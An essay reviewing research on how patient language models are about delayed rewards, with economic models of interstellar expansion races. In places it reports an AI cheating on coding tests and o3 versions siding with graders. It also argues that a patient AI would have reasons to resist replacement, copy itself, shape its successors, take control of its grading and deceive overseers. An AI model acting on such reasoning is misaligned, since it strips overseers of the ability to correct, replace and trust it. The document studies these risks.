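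The researchers ran the same test on 29 other models. Only leading commercial models chose correctly in 95% to 100% of cases: the Claude family, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and o3. The smaller Claude models used a crude two-way rule that failed at longer deadlines. Although the test concerns deadlines rather than time preference, it matters for measuring time preference because a model that pays little attention to when a reward arrives can look very patient on a questionnaire simply by picking the larger number.

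The small model's mistakes are odd, because its internal activity contains a good deal of information about time. Rios-Sialer and colleagues recorded that activity for 4,588 prompts with horizons from seconds to centuries, and found that it represented the horizons in order of length. They copied activity from one run into another to see which parts of the network changed the answer. The parts with the most effect were in the upper half of the network. The choice formed in the few steps between the end of the user's message and the start of the reply. The same region carries unrelated information about how reliable a chain of reasoning is, so it is not devoted to patience.

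The team also used a technique called steering to change the model's choices directly. They found a direction in the model's internal activity that separates long-term from short-term answers, and added it while the model was running. At the best setting, the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one rose about 3.4-fold. Adding the opposite direction made short-term answers more likely. In open-ended writing, the model's replies moved from dealing with emergencies to planning strategy as the researchers increased the steering strength, but slightly stronger steering made the text worse.

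The paper calls this evidence suggestive, and it comes from one small model and one kind of financial question. If the finding holds for larger models, whoever runs a system could change its patience without retraining it, so a rival could not rely on a month-old measurement of that patience.

### Pressure

A change in wording can have an even larger effect. In September 2026, Ozer and Nti gave the Kirby questionnaire to three Chinese models (Kimi K3, Qwen3.7-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro) and to GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each model answered all 27 questions 30 times in each condition. They shuffled the questions and put the immediate reward first in half of the runs. They also multiplied the sums by 1.3 in half of the runs, in case a model had memorised answers to the published version.

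Without any pressure, the seven models' median k ranged from 0.0003 to 0.006, all lower (more patient) than the human figure. The most patient model would give up $100 now for about $111 in a year, while the least patient would require about $319. The EconEvals interest rates imply between $104 and $112. The two experiments had no models in common, so some of the gap may reflect real differences between models, but the questions also differed in the sums at stake and in whose money it was.

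Telling the models in a fresh conversation that they were under pressure raised k 2.8-fold on average. Most of the rise came from Qwen3.7-Plus, Gemini 3.6 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5, and k did not change in the other three models. A version that described repeated failure and criticism without using the word "pressure" raised k only 1.4-fold, and that effect disappeared without the runs in which the model gave the same letter for every question.

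The largest change was a 12.6-fold rise in k, which occurred when the model received the same pressure sentence as a follow-up after answering the questionnaire once. The model moved towards immediate rewards in 87% of the 209 paired conversations and away from them in 1.4%. A 12.6-fold rise would take a model's k from 0.0016, an eighth of the human figure, to 0.02, which is above the human figure and would make the model less patient than people.

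Ozer and Nti conclude that a model treats a repeated question as a request for a different answer, and that its k behaves more like a passing state than a stable trait. The conclusion about k seems right, since the same model can look patient and impatient within one conversation. The conclusion about repeated questions is plausible but less certain. They had no condition that repeated the questionnaire without mentioning pressure, so they cannot separate the effect of being asked twice from the effect of pressure on a model that can see its first answers. The follow-up also asked for "honest responses", which could imply that the first answers were not honest.

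### What do the answers measure?

Unlike a person who chooses to wait for money, a language model in these experiments gives nothing up. It receives no money, and it doesn't wait, because the conversation ends whichever option it picks. Its answer might reflect its own preference, a guess about what the user would want, or a pattern learned from economics texts.

The evidence that models have a time preference of their own is weak. In a pilot for their experiment, Ozer and Nti gave the questionnaire to a Qwen chatbot, which chose the delayed reward on all 27 questions and explained that an "AI has no immediate financial need or subjective time preference". This could mean that the chatbot was perfectly patient, or that it had no stake in the question. After the pressure follow-up, it chose the immediate reward on 21 of the 27 questions.

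Mazyaki and colleagues found that DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 mini leaned towards the future when told to answer as an AI, and concluded that these models regard themselves as future-oriented. But the same models leaned towards the future when told to answer as a finance minister. The models may have been playing an AI as human writers usually describe one. Steering does not settle whether a model has a preference, because an internal direction that changes its answer could represent a preference or just the kind of answer that seems called for.

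There is better evidence that models try to answer on the user's behalf. The EconEvals prompt includes an explicit instruction to do so. In one run out of 20, Gemini 3 Pro Preview chose $100 now over $105 in a month. Its stated reasons were that the user might need cash in an emergency, that the payer might default, and that $5 was too little for a month of keeping track of the debt. A perfectly patient adviser could give the same reasons to a client whose circumstances it did not know, since none of them depends on preferring earlier wellbeing.

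Models can also adopt someone else's time preference on request. When Fish and colleagues stated the user's interest rate in the prompt, the 15 models they tested followed it with at least 94% accuracy, even though the user would have been nearly indifferent between the offers. This ability may matter more than a model's default time preference when a state or company hands decisions to an AI system, because the system could use the discount rate its owner gave it.

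Copying from economics texts could explain much of the rest. Rates between 4% and 8% are close to the returns that textbooks and financial advisers often assume. A model that compared each offer with an ordinary investment would produce such rates even if it had no time preference. Opportunity cost also makes market interest rates poor evidence of people's time preference. A hyperbolic curve could also come from the training text, which includes writing by people who discount hyperbolically and by economists who write about it. Multiplying the Kirby sums by 1.3 stops a model from reciting memorised answers, but not from applying a general lesson that waiting is sensible.

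Hypothetical answers can also be a poor guide to behaviour, and none of the experiments on patience made a model give up something it was working towards in order to get more of it later. Ozer and Nti also gave GPT-5.6 Sol 200 hypothetical workplace dilemmas, and it never chose the improper shortcut. When they set it 120 coding tasks in which one of the tests contradicted the written specification, it cheated in 103 of them. Adding a sentence saying that the specification took priority eliminated the cheating in every model tested. The mismatch therefore appeared only when the instructions left the priority unclear, and plans that run for decades would leave a great deal unclear.

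### From months to millennia

Suppose a model really had a k of 0.0016 per day, the patient end of the range that Rios-Sialer and colleagues report. If its curve is hyperbolic, a reward ten years away keeps about 15% of its value. A probe at a tenth of light speed would take 100,000 years to travel 10,000 light years, and a reward that far in the future keeps about 2 parts in 100,000 of its value.

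An exponential discounter with a rate of about 21% a year would also value the ten-year reward at 15%, but would value the reward 100,000 years away at effectively nothing. The table shows the same calculation for the most and least patient of Ozer and Nti's seven models and for the human figure, each time using the exponential curve that matches the hyperbola at ten years.

| k per day | Value left after 10 years, on either curve | After 100,000 years, hyperbolic | After 100,000 years, exponential |
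|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 (most patient model) | 48% | 9 parts in 100,000 | About 10⁻³²⁰⁰ |
| 0.0016 (an eighth of the human figure) | 15% | 2 parts in 100,000 | About 10⁻⁸⁴⁰⁰ |
| 0.006 (least patient model) | 4% | 5 parts in a million | About 10⁻¹³⁶⁰⁰ |
| 0.013 (human figure) | 2% | 2 parts in a million | About 10⁻¹⁶⁹⁰⁰ |

On the hyperbolic curve, the most patient model values the distant reward only about forty times as much as the human figure implies, whereas switching between the two curves changes the value by thousands of orders of magnitude. Whether a model would value distant stars therefore depends far more on the shape of the curve than on k. On the hyperbolic curve, the growing number of stars within reach would more than offset the discount.

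No experiment justifies extending either curve to 100,000 years. Researchers have estimated rates only from delays of up to five years, and 100,000 years is 20,000 times as long. Even within five years, GPT-5's choices look exponential, other models' choices fit neither formula, and Rios-Sialer and colleagues regard it as an open question whether the hyperbolic formula suits language models at all. The questions were also about modest sums of money, which would mean nothing to anyone in 100,000 years. A model asked about the distant future might reason about ethics or the survival of civilization instead of making a financial calculation. In that case, we could learn very little about its answer from its choices about $55 next spring.

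The tests are also too coarse at the patient end of the scale. Someone who discounts at 1%, 0.01% or one part in a billion a year would choose to wait in all 27 Kirby questions and receive the minimum k of 0.00016. The EconEvals method works in steps of a tenth of a percentage point, so it could not distinguish the last two rates. Yet if people with these three rates were all resource-hungry, their ambitions would range from the Sun's neighbourhood to more than a million galaxies.

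## What would set the patience of future AI systems and the people who command them?

Tests on today's models provide little evidence about later, more capable systems, so it helps to consider what might give those systems a time preference. Developers first train a language model to predict human text, then usually train it further with rewards, and users then give it instructions. Each stage could affect the model's patience, and so could the way its goals carry over to situations it didn't encounter in training.

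### Human text

The people who wrote AI systems' training text are mostly impatient in practice. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of experiments in which adults discounted the future by about 33% a year on average, although estimates vary enormously with context. Macroeconomists typically use a rate of around 5%. At 5%, a star that takes 42 years to reach is worth about 13% of one the actor already holds. At 33%, it is worth about one part in 160,000.

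The interest rates that Fish and colleagues measured in language models are much closer to the economists' figure than to the experimental one, as we would expect if the models copied them from economics texts. But the training text also contains arguments like Ramsey's against favouring earlier wellbeing. A model's patience could therefore depend on which kind of writing a question resembles, so that it discounts money at a conventional rate but is very patient about the survival of civilization.

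Growiec and Prettner suggest that evolution made people impatient, since many animals also discount the future and moderate greed helps in an unpredictable environment. A language model did not evolve, so it would have to pick up this kind of impatience from us or from its own training.

### Discount factors and episodes

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts itself to earn more of them. Its designers choose a discount factor, γ, which makes a reward k steps away count γᵏ times as much as an immediate one. With a γ of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much. A step may be one move in a game or one token (a word or part of a word) in a language model's output. A given γ doesn't correspond to any fixed yearly discount rate, because steps can take any length of time.

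*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that almost all training frameworks for language models switch this discounting off by setting γ to 1, and that many give a single reward at the end, for instance for a correct answer. If γ were 0.999, a correct answer of 1,000 tokens would earn about 37% of the full reward, and one of 100 tokens about 91%. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) explains that designers choose 1 to avoid rewarding long answers less than short ones.

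These models need not be perfectly patient, because training rewards cover only an episode, which is one complete attempt at a task. With a γ of 1, success in the last minute of a one-hour episode counts as much as success in the first, but nothing after the episode ends is rewarded. This kind of training gives a model no reason either to care about later events or to be indifferent to them.

A discount factor (γ) below 1 would not settle whether an AI system is impatient, because γ is a setting of the learning algorithm. It determines how strongly a reward reinforces the actions that came before it, and the finished model need not contain anything that corresponds to it. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, notes that researchers train game-playing agents with discounting and then compare their undiscounted scores, which is a different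 objective. Some researchers train one agent with several discount factors. Researchers often choose a low value for purely practical reasons. It tends to make training more stable, even if the task involves no discounting (*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

Suppose two robots are trained with a discount factor (γ) of 0.99 to cross a maze, so that shorter routes earn more. One might come to prefer early rewards. The other might come to want only to reach an exit, and take short routes out of habit. Both would do equally well in the maze, but if someone offered them a much better exit that would open in a year, only the second would clearly have a reason to wait.

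Longer episodes could teach more patient behaviour. A company could have an agent run a business for twenty simulated years and reward it only for the final balance, so the agent would have to learn to invest. But developers cannot wait a thousand years to see whether a plan worked, so they could reward thousand-year plans only in simulation or by judging them in advance. Concern for the distant future would more likely come from instructions or from a goal that happened to extend that far.

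### Instructions and goals

An AI system's principals, the people or organisations it works for, can tell it how far ahead to look, and current models already follow a stated interest rate closely. But the resulting patience lasts only as long as the instruction. If one government told a system to prepare a fleet over a century and the next government cancelled the order, the system would stop. Many instructions also leave the time horizon open. "Run the port well" does not specify how to weigh this year's traffic against the state of the harbour in 2200.

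A system may also learn goals of its own in training. If such a goal does not specify when it should be achieved, the system is patient by default. One that simply wanted more theorems to be proved would value a proof in the year one million as much as a proof today. It would also want more resources, since more computers could prove more theorems. But training on short mathematics problems could just as well produce a system that wanted only to finish the problem in front of it. Both systems would get the same training scores, so developers could not use those scores to tell them apart.

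Recent research on reinforcement learning bears indirectly on the patience of future AI systems. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) gives a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward for its own sake. Apollo Research and OpenAI had reported signs of this in OpenAI's o3 in July 2026. They took versions from different stages of training and taught each that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. The later versions sided more with the grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), vigji tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect.

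An AI that seeks reward could be impatient or extremely patient. If it cared only about its score in the current episode, it might look only a few hours ahead. If it cared about all its future scores, it would have a reason to take control of the grading and defend that control for as long as possible. Either kind could side with the grader, so that behavior doesn't show how patient a model is. A more direct test would be to ask versions of a model from before and after reinforcement learning the same questions about delayed rewards. Olmo 3's developers have published both versions.

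*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) considers agents with conflicting objectives in an environment that copies some of them according to their behaviour. Ways of resolving the conflict persist if the environment rewards them. An agent with both short-term and long-term aims might therefore come to favour whichever aims its selectors rewarded, even if its designers had intended otherwise. The evidence is a theory of an idealized learner and experiments on small networks, and the paper does not claim that deployed language models work the same way.

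### Long tasks

AI systems are rapidly getting better at long tasks, but this does not mean they are becoming more patient. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI capabilities, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025 and is doubling about every 3.6 months.

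METR's "time horizon" measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete. It is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, so an agent might finish a 27-hour task in an afternoon. Solving a thousand one-hour problems in a row does not count as a thousand-hour task, because the problems are independent. The score does not depend on how much the model values later outcomes.

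If the doubling continued, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours, or one working year, in a little under two years. METR (2026) warns against speculating about what a horizon of months or years would mean, partly because its tasks are self-contained, while most human projects of that length require collaboration. Longer horizons could still affect patience indirectly, since developers who want systems to manage longer projects will probably train them on longer episodes.

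### The prospect of replacement

AI companies replace their models often, so even a patient system faces a high hazard rate. Suppose a system weighs all dates equally but expects a 50% chance each year that its owners will replace it with one that has different goals, and that its projects would end when it did. It would give up one unit now only for the prospect of at least two next year. The chance that it would still be running when a probe reached Proxima Centauri, 42 years after launch, is about one in four trillion. Under cubic expansion, 99% of the value it could expect would come within about 14 years, too soon for a probe at a tenth of light speed to reach another star.

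The result is very different if the replacement has the same goals. Growiec and Prettner make the equivalent point about people. In their model, a selfish person's yearly discount factor is (1 − M)(1 − m), where M is the yearly chance that humanity dies out and m is the yearly chance that a person dies. For a family of constant size that cares about every generation equally, the factor is 1 − M, because each birth makes up for a death.

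The model extends easily to the replacement of AI systems, though Growiec and Prettner do not apply it that way. If m is the yearly chance of replacement and s is the chance that a replacement keeps its predecessor's goals, the yearly discount factor is (1 − M)(1 − m(1 − s)). The table uses an m of 50% and omits M.

| Chance that each replacement keeps the goals | Effective loss of value per year | Value left after 42 years | Value left after 10,000 years |
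|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 2 parts in 10 trillion | About 10⁻³⁰¹⁰ |
| 90% | 5% | 12% | About 10⁻²²³ |
| 99% | 0.5% | 81% | About 10⁻²² |
| 99.99% | 0.005% | 99.8% | 61% |

A 99% chance that its successors keep its goals is enough to make the nearest star attractive to an AI system, but a system that wanted stars 1,000 light years away would need far more reliable successors, which exact copying could provide. Growiec and Prettner also calculate the discount factor for a genetic lineage. Children only partly protect the lineage against a parent's death, because each child carries about half of the parent's genes. An exact copy of an AI system would carry all of its goals, so copying could protect the system against being switched off more completely than having children protects a parent against death.

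A patient system therefore has reasons to influence the training of its successors, to copy itself and to resist replacement. It also has a reason to act early on projects that can continue after it is gone, such as sending self-replicating probes out of the Solar System. The threat of replacement could make a patient system rush to take steps that nobody can reverse.

A system's patience would depend on the risk it perceives, as Growiec and Prettner stress for humans. A developer that promised to store old models and perhaps run them again could make a system more patient, if the system believed the promise.

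### Extinction risk and human patience

Growiec and Prettner built their model to explain why people invest so little in preventing their own extinction. Suppose that a person's yearly risk of dying individually, m, is 1.5%, and the yearly risk of everyone dying, M, is 0.1%. A selfish person then discounts the future at about 1.6% a year. Someone who cares equally about all their descendants discounts it at about 0.1%, because their children can outlive them but would not survive extinction. If M rises to 1%, the selfish rate rises to about 2.5% and the other rate rises tenfold, to about 1%.

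Growiec and Prettner conclude that people become more impatient when they acknowledge a risk of extinction, and so less willing to pay for long-term measures against it. They allow an exception if people believe a particular measure will reduce the risk.

The paradox depends on the assumption that the danger is constant and permanent. If the yearly risk of extinction is always M, humanity can expect to last about 1/M years. Halving a risk of 0.1% then adds about 1,000 years, whereas halving a risk of 1% adds only about 100, so prevention looks less worthwhile when the danger is greater. But the danger might instead be a single crisis, such as the arrival of superhuman AI, after which humanity would be fairly safe. In that case, removing a 10% chance of extinction would save ten times as much of the future as removing a 1% chance. A government that saw AI this way would have more reason to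 act as its estimate of the danger rose.

Settling other stars would change both the size and the kind of risk a civilization faces. Once it had many independent settlements, the others could make up for the loss of one. It would still have to discount the future for dangers that could reach every settlement, such as a war between them.

### States, firms, founders and foundations

The same reasoning applies to institutions if m is the chance that the people in charge lose control and s is the chance that their successors want the same things. A state may last for centuries while its governments change every few years. Almost every new government will keep defending the borders, but many would cancel a predecessor's space programme. One state can therefore be patient about its territory and impatient about distant stars. An autocrat may stay in office longer, but successors are less likely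 to share an autocrat's personal ambitions.

A firm's shareholders compare its projects with other investments. If they can earn 7% a year elsewhere, a project that pays off after 42 years must return about seventeen times its cost. They don't have to live to see the payoff, because they can sell their shares to someone younger. But the share price will reflect the value of a distant star only if buyers expect the firm to own the star and profit from it, and nobody can promise that under current law.

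A founder with a controlling stake can overrule such calculations and spend the firm's money on a personal vision of the far future. But the founder may die, sell or lose control, and the heirs may prefer dividends.

Long-lived foundations have no voters or shareholders, and a charter can commit them to a purpose indefinitely, but they can gradually drift from it. If a foundation's leadership changes every ten years and each new group has a 95% chance of keeping the original purpose, the purpose has an even chance of surviving about 135 years. In that time, a probe moving at a tenth of light speed would travel only 13.5 light years. An unchanging AI trustee could prevent the drift. This would be a small case of value lock-in, in which an actor's goals are fixed so that competition no longer changes them.

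Founders and foundations are probably the most likely of these actors to want distant stars for their own sake, but states could more easily pay for the first probes and defend the launch sites.

Longer lifespans would mostly affect the patience of selfish people. If medicine cut a person's yearly risk of death from 1.5% to 0.05%, while extinction risk stayed at 0.1%, the selfish discount rate would fall from about 1.6% to 0.15%, and the average date of the value from cubic expansion would move from 250 to about 2,700 years away. Someone who already cared equally about all their descendants would not become more patient. The 33% discount rate in experiments is more than twenty times the 1.5% risk of death, so mortality can explain only a small part of it. Many people might still prefer money now even if they expected to live for a thousand years. But longer lives would keep rulers and founders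 in charge for longer, which would keep their projects going.

Delegating decisions to AI advisers could make institutions more or less patient. If a ministry didn't specify a discount rate, switching from the most patient model in the experiment by Fish and colleagues to the least patient would reduce the value it placed on a benefit 42 years away from 21% of its full size to 1%, and the ministry might not notice. If rival states all relied on the same model, their policies could become more alike in patience than their citizens are. Rios-Sialer and colleagues recommend controlling a model's time preference explicitly instead of leaving it to emerge from training. Officials who use an AI adviser could start by choosing a discount rate and publishing it.

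### Would short-sighted AI be safer?

Developers could try to build AI systems that care only about the next hour or day, which researchers call myopic. They might want to do this because many of the most dangerous plans involve waiting. To seize power, a system might have to hide its aims for months and give up easy rewards while it gathered resources. If its concern for the future halved with each day of delay, a reward thirty days away would count for about a billionth of its full value. Such a system would also have little reason to mind if its owners planned to switch it off next week, and no reason of its own to colonize the Galaxy.

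Medical imaging provides small, uncertain evidence. *What Matters in Reinforcement Learning for Tractography* (2023) describes agents that trace nerve fibres through scans of the brain's white matter. These agents can collect extra reward by looping inside the white matter instead of following a fibre to its end. Most of the agents in the study did best with discount factors between 0.5 and 0.85, well below the usual 0.9 to 0.99. One explanation in the paper is that looping reduces reward at first and increases it only later, so an agent that gives little weight to later reward does not learn to loop. This is a hypothesis, and earlier work on the same problem had generally found better results with higher discount factors.

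Short-sightedness also encourages haste. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* explains that discounting penalizes every wasted step, whereas an agent that doesn't discount has no incentive to reach its goal sooner. A hasty system might skip safety checks because they take time. A short-sighted system could also do great harm within its horizon. A mind that runs a thousand times faster than a person's would experience nearly three years in a day, so a one-day horizon might leave it plenty of time to plan.

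Such a system would also ignore later harm, such as the failure in twenty years of a dam it designed. Developers could ask human overseers to score each decision for its likely long-term effects, and try to make the system pursue only today's score. It might then do useful long-term work, as long as the overseers could predict the effects well. But it would also have a reason to deceive the overseers to get a higher score.

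Building a system with only short-term goals is also difficult. The obvious method is to train it on short episodes with a low discount factor, but neither guarantees that the system's own goals will be short-term. A system whose goal is to have theorems proved, no matter when, could pass every short test and start planning for the long term only when someone gave it the opportunity.

Even a reliably short-sighted system could put its owners at a disadvantage. If one firm's AI reinvested everything at 7% a year while its rival's paid out all its profits, the first firm would be about 29 times as large as the second after fifty years. The rival's owners could avoid this by ordering their system to invest. A state could have a short-sighted system build an interstellar probe by rewarding it for each stage of the work. In both cases the owners would have to supply the long-term plan themselves,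 and the state would have to keep to its plan for decades before the probe reached even the nearest star.

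## When does patience lead to a race, and when does it allow waiting?

An actor that has no rivals and cares about the next ten billion years loses little by spending a few thousand of them preparing, but the same patience may lead it to race if it has rivals.

### One patient actor

The reachable universe shrinks by about one part in five billion a year. At that rate, Ord calculates that waiting a million years would put about 0.02% of its galaxies out of reach, waiting 100 million years about 2%, and waiting a billion years about 20%. But even a short delay sounds terrible in absolute terms. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) estimated that every second of delay in colonizing our supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, loses more than ten trillion potential human lives.

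An actor choosing a launch date has to compare this loss with the benefits of delay. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) rejects a "grand strategy of haste" because only the relative loss matters, and it is tiny. A year of extra work on the probes makes up for the delay if it improves the outcome by one part in five billion. Bostrom similarly argued that, for someone who wants as many good lives as possible, cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Ord's figures suggest about 50 million years, the time the reachable volume takes to shrink by 1%.

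Both calculations leave out time preference. Waiting a year also postpones every later benefit, so an actor with a constant discount rate loses a fraction of their value roughly equal to its yearly discount rate plus the one part in five billion.

| Yearly discount rate | Value lost by waiting one year | Longest wait worth accepting for a 1% better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1 year |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 100 years |
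| One part in a billion | 1.2 parts in a billion | About 8 million years |
| Zero | 0.2 parts in a billion | About 50 million years |

If nobody else can launch, the most patient actor has the least reason to hurry, even though it wants the distant stars most.

Danger at home can be a reason not to wait. If there is a 0.1% chance each year of a catastrophe that would end the whole project, a year's delay reduces the project's expected value by 0.1%, about five million times the loss from the expansion of space. A lone actor might then settle a few nearby stars early as insurance and take its time deciding about the rest. Bostrom also considers someone who cares only about people already alive. That person has to weigh safety against speed, because those people may die before anyone can use the new resources. An ageing ruler who wanted to enjoy a galaxy in person would have the same reason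 to hurry.

### Two actors and one prize

Now suppose another power can launch probes too. Economists often study such rivalries with a contest model associated with Gordon Tullock. Each side spends resources that it cannot get back, perhaps on better engines or more probes. If one side spends x and the other spends y, the first wins with probability x/(x + y). The model works equally well if that fraction is the first side's share of the stars.

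An actor that values the prize at V and spends x against a rival's y expects to gain Vx/(x + y) − x. It should keep spending until one more unit raises its expected winnings by only one unit, which happens when Vy/(x + y)² = 1. If both actors value the prize at V, they spend the same amount, V/4 each, and together use up half the prize's value. Each then expects to gain V/4, when splitting the prize peacefully would have given each V/2.

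The contest is much milder if only one actor cares about the prize. In the table, a patient actor values the prize at 100 and the rival's valuation varies.

| Rival's value | Patient actor spends | Rival spends | Patient actor's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| 50 | 22 | 11 | 67% |
| 10 | 8.3 | 0.8 | 91% |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 99% |

In the last row, total spending is about 1. The rival values the prize at only 1, so it won't spend much, and the patient actor needs to spend only enough to discourage it. In this model, total spending is always less than the prize is worth to the side that values it less.

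The result doesn't depend much on the exact formula. If the higher spender always won, two equally keen rivals would on average spend the prize's full value between them. If one valued the prize at 100 and the other at 1, their average combined spending would be only about 0.5. More rivals would use up more of the prize, and ten equally keen actors in Tullock's model would together spend 90% of its value.

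Small differences in patience can make the race much less intense. Under cubic expansion, the value of distant stars relative to what an actor already holds is inversely proportional to the cube of its discount rate. If the rival's discount rate is twice the patient actor's, the rival values expansion an eighth as much. The patient actor then wins 89% of the time, and total spending falls to about 11, from 50 when the two are equally patient. An intense race therefore requires at least two rivals that are both resource-hungry and similarly patient.

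Even an impatient state might build probes to defend itself, rather than to claim stars, if it feared that a rival's fleet would turn back and attack it. A race could also continue because a power that could not tell whether its rival was patient would have to prepare for the possibility that it was. Telling may be especially hard with an AI system, whose patience may be easy to change without anyone outside noticing.

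The model also sets no limit on budgets. A power that owns one solar system can't spend a quarter of the value of the Galaxy, so it would spend whatever still improved its chances. Spending on speed would soon stop helping. With a perfectly efficient launcher, sending a one-tonne probe at 99% of light speed to each of the 20 billion reachable galaxies would take less than eight hours of the Sun's output. If fuel for braking made each probe a thousand times heavier, the launches would take most of a year's output. Raising the speed to 99.9% would take about three and a half times as much energy and shorten the trip by less than 1%. But rivals could also compete by sending more probes or arming them, with no obvious stopping point. How much of the prize a race would consume is an open question.

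### What a head start is worth

In the 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Shulman imagines a state that releases self-replicating machines into the Solar System. If they double 12 times in a year, the state ends up with 4,096 times as many. A rival a year behind in technology might find that machines loyal to the leader already occupied the Moon and all the asteroids. It could not easily force them out, because the leader's industry would be so much larger. Matching the leader's technology would not let the rival catch up either, because growth would by then depend on natural resources the leader had already taken. *How to Make the Future Better*, from the research organisation Forethought, gives the same concern, that a temporary lead could become permanent, as one reason to work on space governance.

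Shulman thinks monthly doubling is achievable partly because the best solar cells already take less than a year to generate the energy used to make them. He expects roughly another tenfold improvement from a much larger industry with much better technology. He also points to fruit flies, which can multiply a hundredfold in weeks, as proof that physics allows small machines to copy themselves quickly.

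The size of the lead depends on the doubling time. If industry doubled every three months, a one-year lead would make the leader's industry 16 times as large as its rival's. If it doubled once a year, the leader's industry would be only twice as large. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that physical industry will take off later than AI research and grow more slowly. It estimates that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years, while AI algorithms do so in a year or less. Efficiency doesn't measure how fast factories could copy themselves, but the estimate suggests that the early doublings would take longer than a month.

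Exponential growth in the Solar System would also be brief. By Shulman's figures, the rest of the Solar System offers about two billion times as much solar energy as Earth receives, or 31 doublings. Machines that doubled every month could go from using all of Earth's sunlight to using all of the Sun's in under three years. A year's lead could decide who owned the Solar System, but once all of the Sun's energy was in use, the leader could grow only as fast as its probes could travel.

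### Overtaking

If two identical probes leave a year apart, the earlier one reaches every star a year before the other. The value of that year depends on how quickly a probe can fortify its landing site. If fortifying a site takes a month, the earlier probe could keep every star it reaches, but if it takes a century, the later one would arrive in time to fight over each star.

A later probe may also be faster. Suppose one power launches at a tenth of light speed and another waits 20 years and launches at a fifth. Forty years after the first launch, both probes will have travelled four light years, so the later one will be first to reach even the nearest star, Proxima Centauri. In general, if the early probe flies at speed v and the later one launches T years afterwards at a higher speed w, the later probe takes the lead at a distance of Tvw/(w − v).

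Waiting gets a probe to its target sooner if speeds are improving each year by a fraction greater than 1 divided by the length of the trip in years. A 42-year trip is worth postponing only while engines improve by more than about 2.4% a year, but for a 10,000-year trip, just over 0.01% is enough. An actor that wants distant stars therefore has more reason to wait for better engines than one that wants only the nearest, even when it has rivals. Hanson's model of the frontier addresses the further question of when later colonists should set out from the stars they have settled.

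The advantage of waiting disappears as probe speeds approach the speed of light. If a probe moving at 99% of light speed has a one-year lead, even a rival moving at light speed would catch up only after travelling 99 light years. That lead protects the leader's nearest stars but very little of the Galaxy, whose disc is a thousand times wider. At 99.99% of light speed, each year of lead would protect a distance of about 10,000 light years. Very patient rivals could therefore wait while their engines improved, then rush to launch once there was little speed left to gain.

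### Launching before deciding

Will Aldred argued in an online debate about AI welfare that such a rush would affect which values spread through space. His best guess is that engineers will learn to build probes that travel at nearly the speed of light before anyone works out what to do with the cosmos. A power in a race would have to launch its probes as soon as they were ready, so it would load them with values that it might have rejected after more thought. It would also have used most of its computing power to try to win, leaving little for working out which values to send. Advice from very capable AI systems might not solve the problem, because Aldred doubts that superhuman skill in most fields guarantees skill in philosophy.

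One reply was that it is unclear how rushed probes would fix anything permanently, since slightly faster ones launched a few years later could overtake them. Aldred agreed that this was unclear, but pointed out that once engineers reached the physical limit, there would be no faster probes to wait for. This seems right, although a power that launched probes at 99% of light speed could still lose most of the Galaxy to one that waited until its probes could reach 99.99%.

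Aldred also gave several reasons why the race might be less rushed than he feared. A power with a clear lead could use part of it to think. A power that launched late would still get some of the stars, though possibly far fewer. If an actor believed that only a very particular kind of future was worth much, it could prefer one probe with the right values to a trillion with hastily chosen ones. If AI systems made most of the decisions, they might find ways to coordinate that people could not.

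A power could also launch first and decide later, by sending probes with orders to hold stars and await instructions. Light sent now can reach galaxies up to 16.5 billion light years away, a limit that Ord calculates is currently shrinking by about one light year a year. Probes that average 99% of light speed can reach 99% as far, so a signal sent from home as late as about 165 million years after launch could still reach every galaxy they might settle.

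Keeping the probes obedient would be difficult, because they would need to defend their stars for millions of years without developing aims of their own, and then accept new aims from home. Whoever controlled the transmitter by then would gain control of the probes and their stars, even if they had seized the transmitter from the people who built the probes, and this would be a strong motive for a coup. A short period of reflection would be much safer than a long one, and even a thousand years is probably more than most racing powers would otherwise allow themselves.

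### Does patience help rivals cooperate?

In the theory of repeated games, patience usually makes cooperation easier. Imagine two powers that decide each year whether to hold back or grab. If both hold back, each gets 3. A power that grabs while the other holds back gets 5, and the other gets nothing. If both grab, each gets 1. Suppose each power holds back until the other grabs, and then grabs every year afterwards.

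Let β be the weight a power gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. Holding back for ever brings 3 every year, which is worth 3/(1 − β). Grabbing now brings 5 this year and 1 in every later year, which is worth 5 + β/(1 − β). Holding back is at least as good when β is at least one half, so any power with a discount rate below 100% a year would hold back.

In this model, cooperation over long distances requires patience, because slow detection makes the condition stricter. If a cheat could keep its gains for a century before the other side responded, each round of the game would in effect last 100 years, and only powers with a discount rate below about 0.7% a year would hold back. With a lag of 10,000 years, the limit would be 0.007%.

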